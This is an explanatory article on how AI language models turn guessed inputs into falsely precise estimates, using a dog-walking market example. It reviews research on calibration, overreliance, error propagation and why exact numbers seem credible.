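# Precise-looking estimates in AI reasoning and misplaced trust

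## What counts as a precise-looking estimate, and when is trust in it misplaced?

People often ask AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for quantities that nobody has measured. The models commonly answer by breaking the question into parts, guessing a number for each part and multiplying. The result can look like a calculation from data even when the model guessed most of the numbers.

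Suppose someone who wants to start a dog-walking business asks a model how much a city's households spend on paid dog walking each week. The model answers $592,207 and shows how it got there.

| Input | Value | Where it came from | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in the city | 520,000 | Looked up | 520,000 households |
| Share that own a dog | 0.38 | Guessed | 197,600 households |
| Share of dog owners that use a paid walker | 0.06 | Guessed | 11,856 households |
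| Walks per week for each of them | 2.7 | Guessed | 32,011 walks |
| Price of a walk | $18.50 | Guessed | $592,207 |

Only the number of households is known. The other four inputs are guessed quantities, meaning numbers that the model supplies from judgement, without measuring them or looking them up. It could perhaps have looked some of them up, since surveys cover pet ownership and dog walkers advertise their prices, but they still count as guessed because it didn't. Each guess here is also an intermediate estimate, because it is a step towards a final answer. The steps that the reader sees are called the working.

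### Arithmetic, precision and accuracy

The multiplication in the table is correct, but that only guarantees that the result follows from the inputs. If 3% of dog owners use a paid walker, rather than the assumed 6%, the true figure is half as large, and rechecking the multiplication won't reveal the error. The choice of factors is a judgement too. A household with two dogs may pay more per walk, and one that hires a walker only during holidays is hard to represent in a weekly average.

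Precision is how finely someone states a number, and accuracy is how close the number is to the truth. (Measurement scientists also use "precision" for how closely repeated measurements agree.) If a city spends $1.1 million a week, an estimate of $592,207 is more precise than "about a million dollars" but less accurate, because it is too low by nearly half.

False precision is stating a number more finely than the evidence allows. By the usual convention in science, a product should have no more significant figures than its least precise input. The 0.06 in the table has one significant figure, so the answer should read "about $600,000". The remaining digits come only from the multiplication. The guess of 2.7 walks a week, further up the table, has the same problem, because it is hard to see why anyone would choose it over 2.5 or 3. Rounding the final answer represents the evidence more fairly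 but doesn't make the estimate more accurate, since $600,000 rests on the same four guesses.

### Estimates and problems that supply their inputs

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer that comes from multiplying or adding several guessed quantities. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was skilled at getting good approximate answers from very little data. In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proposed Fermi problems as a challenge for AI, defining them as questions that people can only answer approximately because an exact computation is "either impractical or impossible". One of their examples is how far the sea would rise if all the world's ice melted.

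Unlike the dog-walking estimate, some problems state all their inputs. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, illustrates model reasoning with the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Every number comes from the question or an earlier line, so a reader who knows the method can verify the answer by checking three divisions. Checking the dog-walking estimate the same way would confirm its four multiplications, but four of its five inputs would remain as doubtful as before.

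Which of the two kinds a problem belongs to can depend on the facts supplied with it. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) describes versions of Fermi problems at three levels of difficulty. The easiest version includes the relevant facts with the question, so a model only has to combine them. Without those facts, the model also has to produce them, which introduces guessing.

An estimate, unlike a greatest common divisor, counts as right or wrong only once somebody has set a tolerance. Fermi contests at the Science Olympiads give full points for an answer in the same order of magnitude as the reference answer, according to the same paper. Under that rule, $592,207 would probably earn full points if the truth were $250,000. Someone deciding how many walkers to hire needs a considerably closer estimate than that. A figure to the nearest dollar suggests a much tighter tolerance than four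 guesses are likely to meet.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on trust in AI still takes its basic terms from work on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a chatbot user means accepting an answer or acting on it, whether or not the user claims to trust the chatbot.

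Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Conversely, the owner of the new dog-walking business might think poorly of chatbots and still paste $592,207 into a loan application due that evening. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may accept bad advice through simple error, or because they want to avoid responsibility for a decision. Neither requires much trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do with an answer.

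Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. People can also rely on automation too little, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Heavy use of AI is not in itself overreliance. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, follows earlier research in examining whether users adjust their trust to what the technology can do and keep their own judgement.

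*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) cites a common definition of good reliance as relying on the AI when it is correct and on yourself when it is not. This works well for a dermatologist, who can form a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but less well for someone who asks about dog walking because they have no figure of their own. That person's realistic options are to treat the answer as rough, look up the least certain input, or put off the decision.

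Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them will be true. The answer of $592,207 comes with no stated confidence, so readers have to judge how much to trust it by its appearance, which is a poor guide. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, which makes errors hard to detect.

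Lee and See also apply the word "calibration" to people. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and "overtrust" when it exceeds that. They use "functional specificity" to describe whether a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. This distinction matters for guessed arithmetic, because a current model will multiply five numbers correctly almost every time but may have almost no information about dog walkers in a particular city. A reader who trusts the model as a whole may trust the 6% because the multiplication is reliable.

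### Telling deserved trust from misplaced trust

If an experiment finds that people trust answers more when they can see the working, that alone does not show any harm. The working may have given them a good reason, for example by showing that the price of a walk matches what their neighbours pay. Or the model may be right more often than they had assumed, in which case trusting it more is an improvement.

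There is good evidence that people can trust AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. In a task that involved telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice. All the tasks were choices between two options, and researchers had measured the AI systems' accuracy. A guess about dog walkers in one city has no such track record, so higher trust in it is harder to justify.

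Lowering people's trust as a remedy also has risks. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether, without helping them judge when to rely on it.

An experiment can show whether extra acceptance is deserved only if it reports both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The following example uses invented figures.

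| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Answer with working | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

Taken together, the figures for right and wrong answers show that people became more willing to accept answers in general but no better at discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who saw only the figures for right answers would call the working a success, while someone who saw only those for wrong answers would call it a cause of overreliance. If the working had helped readers spot bad inputs, acceptance of wrong answers would have fallen, or at least risen by less than acceptance of right ones. The pattern is plausible, since Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations raised reliance on both correct and incorrect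 answers.

Berger and colleagues separate discrimination from willingness with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

- Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Higher values mean that people separate right from wrong answers better.
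- Response bias is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. Negative values mean that people lean towards accepting answers, and positive values that they lean towards rejecting them.

In the invented example, d′ barely changes, from 0.38 to 0.42, while c drops from −0.06 to −0.46, so almost all of the effect is greater willingness to take advice. The pooled rates from the real datasets (34% for right advice and 20% for wrong) give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The people in those datasets were roughly as poor at telling right advice from wrong as the imaginary readers, but much more reluctant to take advice.

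Whether greater willingness to accept answers does harm depends on how often the answers are right. If 77 of 100 answers are right, then at the rates in the table, showing the working leads people to accept about 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, which is probably a net benefit. If only 30 are right, people accept 4 or 5 more right answers and 10 or 11 more wrong ones. The number of estimates that count as right also depends on the tolerance, so the same set could be good enough for a quiz but useless for a budget. Trust in an estimate is misplaced when a reader gives it more weight than its accuracy warrants for the decision at hand.

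The most direct experiment would show people the same estimates with and without the guessed arithmetic, and compare how often they accept the good and bad ones. There seems to be no published experiment of exactly this kind, so most of the evidence comes from research on related questions.

### What users see today

Such answers have a very large audience. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the version of ChatGPT that began rolling out to paying and free users in October 2026 can build interactive tools such as calculators into its answers. A calculator works the same way whether its inputs are known or guessed.

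Many models also generate a reasoning trace, text in which they work through the problem before answering. Users rarely see it in full. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can receive a summary written by a separate model but never the raw reasoning, and its current models omit even the summary unless a developer asks for it. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide to reasoning in Gemini, also describes summaries, which may be empty. It is unclear how many people read these traces or summaries. In *Massive Regression*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a post apparently from a Google employee says that a "very small" share of Gemini app users read the model's thoughts, but gives no figure. Everyone who reads an answer can see any working the model includes in it, as in the dog-walking example.

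## How accurate is an answer calculated from guesses?

The figure of $592,207 a week for dog walking comes from multiplying one known number by four guesses. Its error depends on how wrong the guesses are and whether their errors cancel or compound.

### How errors combine

Errors in a product are easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. With logarithms to base 2, an error of one unit means that a guess is double or half the true value, and an error of two units means four times or a quarter. The error in the answer is then the sum of the errors in the guesses. If the errors are independent, so that a high guess for one input gives no clue about the others, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

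σ²(answer) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²

If each guess has a nine-in-ten chance of being right within a factor of 2, and the errors follow a bell-shaped curve on the log scale, the nine-in-ten ranges combine in the same way as standard deviations. With a factor of 2 as one unit, the range for an answer calculated from four guesses is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 units either way, which is a factor of 2² = 4. This is much better than the worst case because some guesses will probably be too high and others too low.

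Assuming the errors are independent is optimistic, though. A model whose guesses are based on a richer city than the real one may overestimate the share of owners who pay for a walker, the number of walks and the price. If all four errors are in the same direction, they add up to 4 units, or a factor of 16.

| Relation between the errors | Answer is right within a factor of | Nine-in-ten range |
|---|---|---|
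| Independent | 4 | $148,000 to $2.4 million |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 9 | $66,000 to $5.3 million |
| All in the same direction | 16 | $37,000 to $9.5 million |

Even if the errors are independent, the chance that the true figure rounds to $600,000 is only about 8%. The first digit of $592,207 is therefore doubtful, and the last digits carry no information about dog walking. Raising the guessed price from $18.50 to $18.51 adds $320 to the answer, more than the final $207.

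In practice, some guesses are much better than others. Suppose dog ownership, walks per week and price are each accurate to within a factor of 1.2, but the share of owners who use a walker is accurate only to within a factor of 4. The answer is then accurate to within a factor of about 4.1. Looking up the three better inputs would narrow this only to 4, so nearly all the benefit of further research would come from checking the 6% figure for walker use. The table lists 0.38 and 0.06 without showing that the second is much less certain.

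### Chains of probabilities

People and models also multiply guesses when they estimate the chance of an event. Suppose the owner of the dog-walking business asks a model how likely it is to make a profit in its first year, and the model lists seven things that all have to go right, such as getting insurance and finding a second walker. If the model gives each step a 70% chance, the result is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. If it gives each step 85%, the result is 32%. Hardly anyone could say which figure is better for finding a second walker, but using 85% instead of 70% for all seven steps raises the answer about fourfold.

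In a 2016 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, called a common misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to just under 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Multiplying Silver's figures for the last two stages gives 25%.

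Yudkowsky mainly blamed a failure to use conditional probabilities. The forecaster has to estimate stage five on the assumption that the candidate has already passed the first four, and a candidate who has done that is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought. He added that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious account of the argument, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

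People also tend to avoid extreme figures. If an outcome requires ten independent steps, giving each a 95% chance makes the outcome 60% likely, while giving each a more modest-looking 80% makes it 11% likely. A forecaster can therefore push the estimate for almost any outcome towards zero by listing more steps. Listing more ways for something to happen raises the estimate. If a business could fail in seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that it fails is 52%.

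Defenders of the method point out that multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so any mistake must be in the figures or in the list of stages. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one was much more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A commenter on the reposted essay quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time.

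Neither side offered much data. Silver's forecast is a single case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The point about conditional figures is more convincing, because people find it hard to imagine being surprised four times in a row and to work out what they would believe by then. A reader who sees seven percentages listed in a model's answer can't tell from the list whether each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

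### When splitting a question helps

Even when errors multiply like this, calculating a total from guesses can be more accurate than guessing it directly. Psychologists have compared the two approaches in people and found that the better choice depends on the question. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), J. Scott Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly gave 151 people either a direct question or the same question split into parts. The split version led to better answers, especially where people knew little about the subject.

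MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found a narrower benefit. They gave ten problems to 280 people, some of whom estimated each quantity directly while the others estimated its parts. The researchers measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the truth, or the reverse if the estimate was too low. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means that the estimate was double or half the true value. These are the average ratios for six of the problems:

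| Quantity | True value | Guessed directly | Guessed in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

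Splitting improved estimates for five of the six large quantities in the experiment and worsened them for three of the four small ones. The researchers' explanation is that people have no feel for numbers in the millions, and splitting lets them estimate smaller numbers instead. But splitting works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't run strongly in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The question about Argentine immigrants met neither condition. One of its parts was the population of the US, which participants typically got wrong by a factor of nearly two.

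MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend considering a split only when the quantity is both very uncertain and likely to have seven or more digits. That threshold is arbitrary because the number of digits depends on the unit. In the dog-walking question, the estimate of $592,207 per week has six digits, but the same estimate per year is about $31 million, which has eight, and the question is no harder. The researchers acknowledge that this is a problem for their rule.

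When people split a question into parts, only 9% of their estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 11% when they estimated the answer directly. They had expected 33% and 39% respectively, so those who worked through the parts were slightly less overconfident. Someone who receives a finished table from a model has not worked through the parts, and may not become more cautious in the same way.

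A misprint in this research suggests that readers don't always notice when a large number is absurd. The 1975 paper gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Later papers cited the figure, and nobody questioned it.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI models. The participants had to rely on what they remembered, while a model may have memorized the exact area of the US, in which case splitting that question would not improve its answer. Few documents are likely to discuss a quantity such as the amount of dog walking in one city, so a model would probably have to estimate it, much as the participants had to estimate their answers.

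### Are made-up numbers better than none?

Even a poor estimate can be better than none. In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander considers someone who guesses that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down in a given month. If the real figure is 20%, the guess is off by a factor of four, but the person is still right that a breakdown is unlikely.

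Alexander's stronger argument is that intuition can be less accurate than a calculation with guessed inputs. A well-known problem is to estimate how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. In the usual version, 1% of the women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or 7.8%, but most doctors say about 80%. If a doctor forgot the 1% and guessed 5%, the calculation would give 30%, which is far too high but much closer than the intuitive answer.

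Only one input in that example is a guess, whereas the dog-walking estimate has four. A commenter on Alexander's post worried that multiplying ten or twenty guesses could compound their errors and give a less accurate answer than a direct estimate. Calculated answers were less accurate than direct estimates for the smaller quantities in MacGregor and Armstrong's study.

Writing guesses down also exposes assumptions. A reader who doubts the 6% can put in another figure and recalculate, but can do little with a statement that "quite a few people pay for dog walking". Alexander similarly argues that people would find it harder to condemn a war under one party's president and excuse it under another's if they had to put a number on the suffering before they knew what the question would be.

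Some readers objected that exact figures can mislead. One wrote that "a fairly small chance" of a breakdown shows that the speaker hasn't looked into the matter, while "a 0.05 probability" sounds as if it came from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up. The "guessed" column in the dog-walking table is such a label, but a model can easily leave it out. Another reader thought anyone who invents numbers has a duty to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds.

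Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more sceptical about acting on such calculations. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he responded to donors who multiply rough figures and choose the charity with the highest expected value (the average of its possible benefits, weighted by probability). His objection applies even when an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. An unusually high rough estimate is probably high partly because of error, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next.

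Karnofsky's remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the calculation. When both follow a bell-shaped curve, each is weighted by one divided by its variance. Suppose the owner of the dog-walking business has reason to think such a city spends about $200,000 a week, give or take a factor of 4. If the errors in the guesses are independent, the estimate of $592,207 is just as uncertain, so the result is the midpoint of the two on the log scale, about $344,000. If the prior were good to within a factor of 2, it would get four times the weight of the estimate, and the result would be about $250,000.

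The same formula gives larger estimates less weight if their uncertainty grows in proportion to their size. With a prior of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 2 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.4, and an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1.

The prior is often a guess as well. David Barry, a commenter, started from an estimate that a type of health charity could save a life for $100, and assumed that this figure came from the top 5% of such charities. If most charities' costs spanned four orders of magnitude, the typical cost would be about $4,500 per life. If they spanned only one, it would be about $260. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can usually write down a reasonable prior for charities, and prefers to state his intuition as intuition. When formulas are too rough, he thinks "the loss of accuracy outweighs the gains to transparency". The philosopher Toby Ord replied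 that he also adjusted estimates towards a prior. He thought the mistake was using unadjusted figures, and that choosing the option with the highest expected value was still right if one calculated it correctly.

Alexander and Karnofsky disagree less than it may appear, since Alexander wants the calculation as a second opinion and Karnofsky objects to treating it as the only one. But both assume that the person has a useful intuition to compare with the calculation, which someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar market may lack. That person could still use Karnofsky's habit of giving more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support. For example, the dog-walking table implies 32,011 walks a week, which is enough work for 800 full-time walkers if each does 40. If local directories list only 90 walkers, at least one of the guesses is probably much too high.

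### Can a model tell how uncertain its estimate is?

Asking the model for a range is another way to find out how rough an estimate is. Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, so ranges given with 90% confidence should have a coverage of about 90%.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, measured how often models' ranges contain the true answer. Their test, FermiEval, is made from Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models could reason briefly before giving a lower and an upper limit as whole powers of ten. On the 500 test questions, ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. The main models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok, chosen because they were cheap to run. All are now old,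 so the 65% is weak evidence of what today's best models can do.

Asking for more confidence made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% when they asked for 95% and 64% when they asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model considers only some of the possibilities each time it answers and so leaves out the extremes, which would explain the pattern.

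They also corrected the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Using questions with known answers, they measured how far each true answer fell outside the model's range. They then found a distance large enough to cover 99% of those cases and extended both ends of every new range by it. If the distance were two powers of ten, for example, a range of 10⁵ to 10⁶ would become 10³ to 10⁸. The share of ranges containing the true answer rose to about 99%, and a score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges improved by more than half.

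The correction is reliable only if the new questions resemble the ones with known answers. A company that asks a model for thousands of similar estimates could collect enough questions with known answers, but someone with a single question about dog walking could not. Even a range that reflects the real uncertainty can be too wide to use, since few business plans would work equally well for a market of $1,000 and one of $100 million.

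In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied how models' confidence changes with the difficulty of the questions. They preregistered the study by publishing their plan in advance, but later changed how they scored one of the tests. Across six sets of questions, eleven models reported an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

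In LifeEval, one of the sets, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability, and researchers can make the task harder by narrowing only the margin. With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, the models were too cautious, reporting 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, and it means that a model's stated confidence is most inflated on the hardest questions.

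These averages combine types of model with very different results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reported 53.5% confidence on LifeEval against an actual 54.2%. Ordinary chat models reported 66.5% against an actual 52.8%. Reasoning models also rounded less. About 61% of their confidence figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for chat models, and the model that rounded least, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the best calibrated. So a precise-looking number is not always falsely precise. The models may have had good grounds for precision here because the life tables could have been in their training data, whereas no such table exists for paid dog walking.

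### Results for newer models

On questions with less familiar answers, stronger models have done much worse. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. The researchers calculated the true values from raw data so the models could not just recall a published figure. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Vague wording may explain some of the misses, since one sample question is about the share of Germans who are "extremely high" in conscientiousness but gives no cut-off.

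The single best guesses were more useful than the ranges. Claude Opus 4.5 was typically off by about 23%, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16% to 21%. If all four guesses in the dog-walking example were that good, the answer would be much more accurate than the calculation with factors of 2 implies. But on one set of health questions, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%. If someone multiplied the answers to related questions together, errors in the same direction would not cancel.

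Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently improve their accuracy or coverage. In a small additional experiment, access to web search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro less accurate, so telling a model to look up an input does not guarantee that the input will be better.

Models did better in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which used 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025. The models could search a collection of news articles from before the outcome, and had to give ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Newer versions generally beat older ones from the same company, and all the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were worse. Coverage fell as the quantities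 grew, from above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it was over 100,000.

Shortfalls of this size matter a good deal when several guesses are multiplied. Suppose a model assigns each of its four dog-walking guesses a 90% chance of being right within a factor of 2, but the true chance is 75%. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the answer extends a factor of about 7 in each direction rather than 4, from roughly $80,000 to $4.3 million.

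Wide ranges can also miss the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to predict how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true ones, yet GPT-5's contained the true value only 15.4% of the time and Gemini 3's only 13.0%, compared with 36.5% for ranges picked at random. The models' ranges were in the wrong place, and widening them would be an inefficient way to fix that.

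A model's confidence can help rank its answers even when it is too high or too low overall. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then attempted 87 of them. It was highly overconfident, but it had usually given higher chances to the problems it solved.

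Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that getting similar answers to a repeated question is weak evidence of accuracy, at least for small models that anyone can download. They tested 15 such models on 529 of the Fermi problems that Kalyan and colleagues had collected. A single answer was within a factor of about 3 of the truth for only 12% to 34% of the problems, depending on the model. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by just 1.7%, because the model made much the same mistake each time. When several copies of a model debated, their answers became much more similar but hardly more accurate.

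Different models tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction, so switching to another model would not have helped much. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to do. The researchers could not tell whether the shared errors came from similar training data or from the questions themselves.

Models can estimate much more accurately when they have good data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers asked models to predict how often an AI system would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and gave them the success rates of about twenty other systems. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the real results closely, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The equivalent for the dog-walking question would be to give the model spending figures from twenty other cities.

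## Why do exact numbers make people believe a source?

An answer of $592,207 seems to be based on better information than "about $600,000", although both rest on the same four guesses. People judge each other in a similar way, and most of the research is on human speakers and written text.

### Exactness as a sign of knowledge

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation depends on shared expectations. Listeners expect speakers to say only what they have grounds to believe, and to give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. If someone says a train leaves at 9:42, they have presumably looked it up, because if they remembered the time only vaguely, they would have said "around quarter to ten".

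Speakers know that listeners find exact numbers more believable. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) recounts how an expedition measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002, in case people thought the team had rounded the figure.

In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) asked 45 people to compare two reports of a marathon. One gave the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes, and the other as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Neither report mentioned the runner-up, but 82% of people thought the second was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind. They may have reasoned that nobody would report hundredths of a second unless the race was close.

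The researchers then tested whether the effect depends on who supplies the number. They told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive, either $30 or $29.75, and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, the average guess was about $21.80 for the round price and $25.05 for the exact one, so guesses were closer to the stated price when it was exact. When a computer program appeared to calculate the price as an average across three shops, the average guesses were about $22.40 and $21.65 respectively, and exactness made no reliable difference.

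Zhang and Schwarz think this is because people don't expect a program to choose its level of detail for their benefit. Averaging several prices is also likely to produce odd cents, regardless of how much anyone knows about the market. But the experiment had only about 28 people per group, and a chatbot is hard to classify because it calculates like a program but writes like a person.

The extra precision also has to be relevant to the question. In another experiment, researchers told some people that the basketball player LeBron James, then fifth in a ranking by shooting percentage, made 50% of his shots, and told others 50.2%. The exact figure raised the average guess for the player in eighth place from 41.0% to 47.3%. It did not reliably change guesses for the player in 108th place, for whom a fifth of a percentage point is irrelevant.

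*Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008) proposes a different explanation, based on five studies of anchoring, the tendency for a first number to pull later estimates towards it. People who see a price of $30 may think in whole dollars and adjust their guess in large steps, while people who see $29.75 may think in cents and take smaller steps, so they stop nearer to the starting price. If this were the only explanation, the effect would be the same whether a shop or a program supplied the price. The DVD experiment is evidence against that, although both processes could be at work.

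### When the inference is sound

When people give each other estimates, exactness is a fairly good sign of knowledge. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them tended to be more confident. The number of significant figures also provided information that people's confidence ratings did not.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. Each group expressed its uncertainty in a different format, such as a range or a best guess plus or minus some error. In all three groups, people tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger. The average correlation between range width and error was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Someone who placed an event in a particular decade might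 be off by a decade or two but was unlikely to be off by a century.

The ranges were still much too narrow. When people were supposed to be 95% sure, their ranges contained the truth only 43% of the time, and the typical person would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. A listener can therefore use precision to tell a speaker's better estimates from their worse ones, but shouldn't assume an estimate is as accurate as its precision suggests.

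Exact numbers make a source more believable only because they are usually hard to give without knowing the subject. A person with a vague idea of a city's size would have to invent the remaining digits and risk being caught. Multiplication removes this difficulty because it can turn any four guesses into a six-digit figure. A model, or a person with a spreadsheet, gets the exact answer first and needs an extra step to round it. The model's figure of $592,207 would look equally exact whether it came from guesses or from a year of studying the city's dog walkers.

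Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe research suggesting that some advisers knowingly give overconfident advice because they expect to benefit. According to *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, trusting a confident person may be reasonable when everyone has the same goal, as on a hiring committee, but is risky with an influencer who is selling a sponsored product. Multiplying guesses can also create a false impression of certainty, even when no one intends to mislead.

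### Choosing whom to believe

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people treat precision as a sign of confidence when they can't see or hear the speaker. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions and judged how confident each person had been. They judged people who gave exact answers, such as 2,611 miles, to be more confident than people who gave round ones, such as 2,600 miles.

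The second experiment imitated the television game *The Price Is Right*. The researchers paid 163 people to guess the prices of items with suggestions from an audience, some round (such as $60) and some more exact (such as $63). When the players then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given the more exact figures.

Players had little else to judge the advisers by, so exact numbers probably influenced them more than they would in ordinary life. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the experiments measured how confident people seemed, not how much they knew, so a charlatan could use false precision to pass as an expert. Oppenheimer warned that a more specific claim is easier to get wrong.

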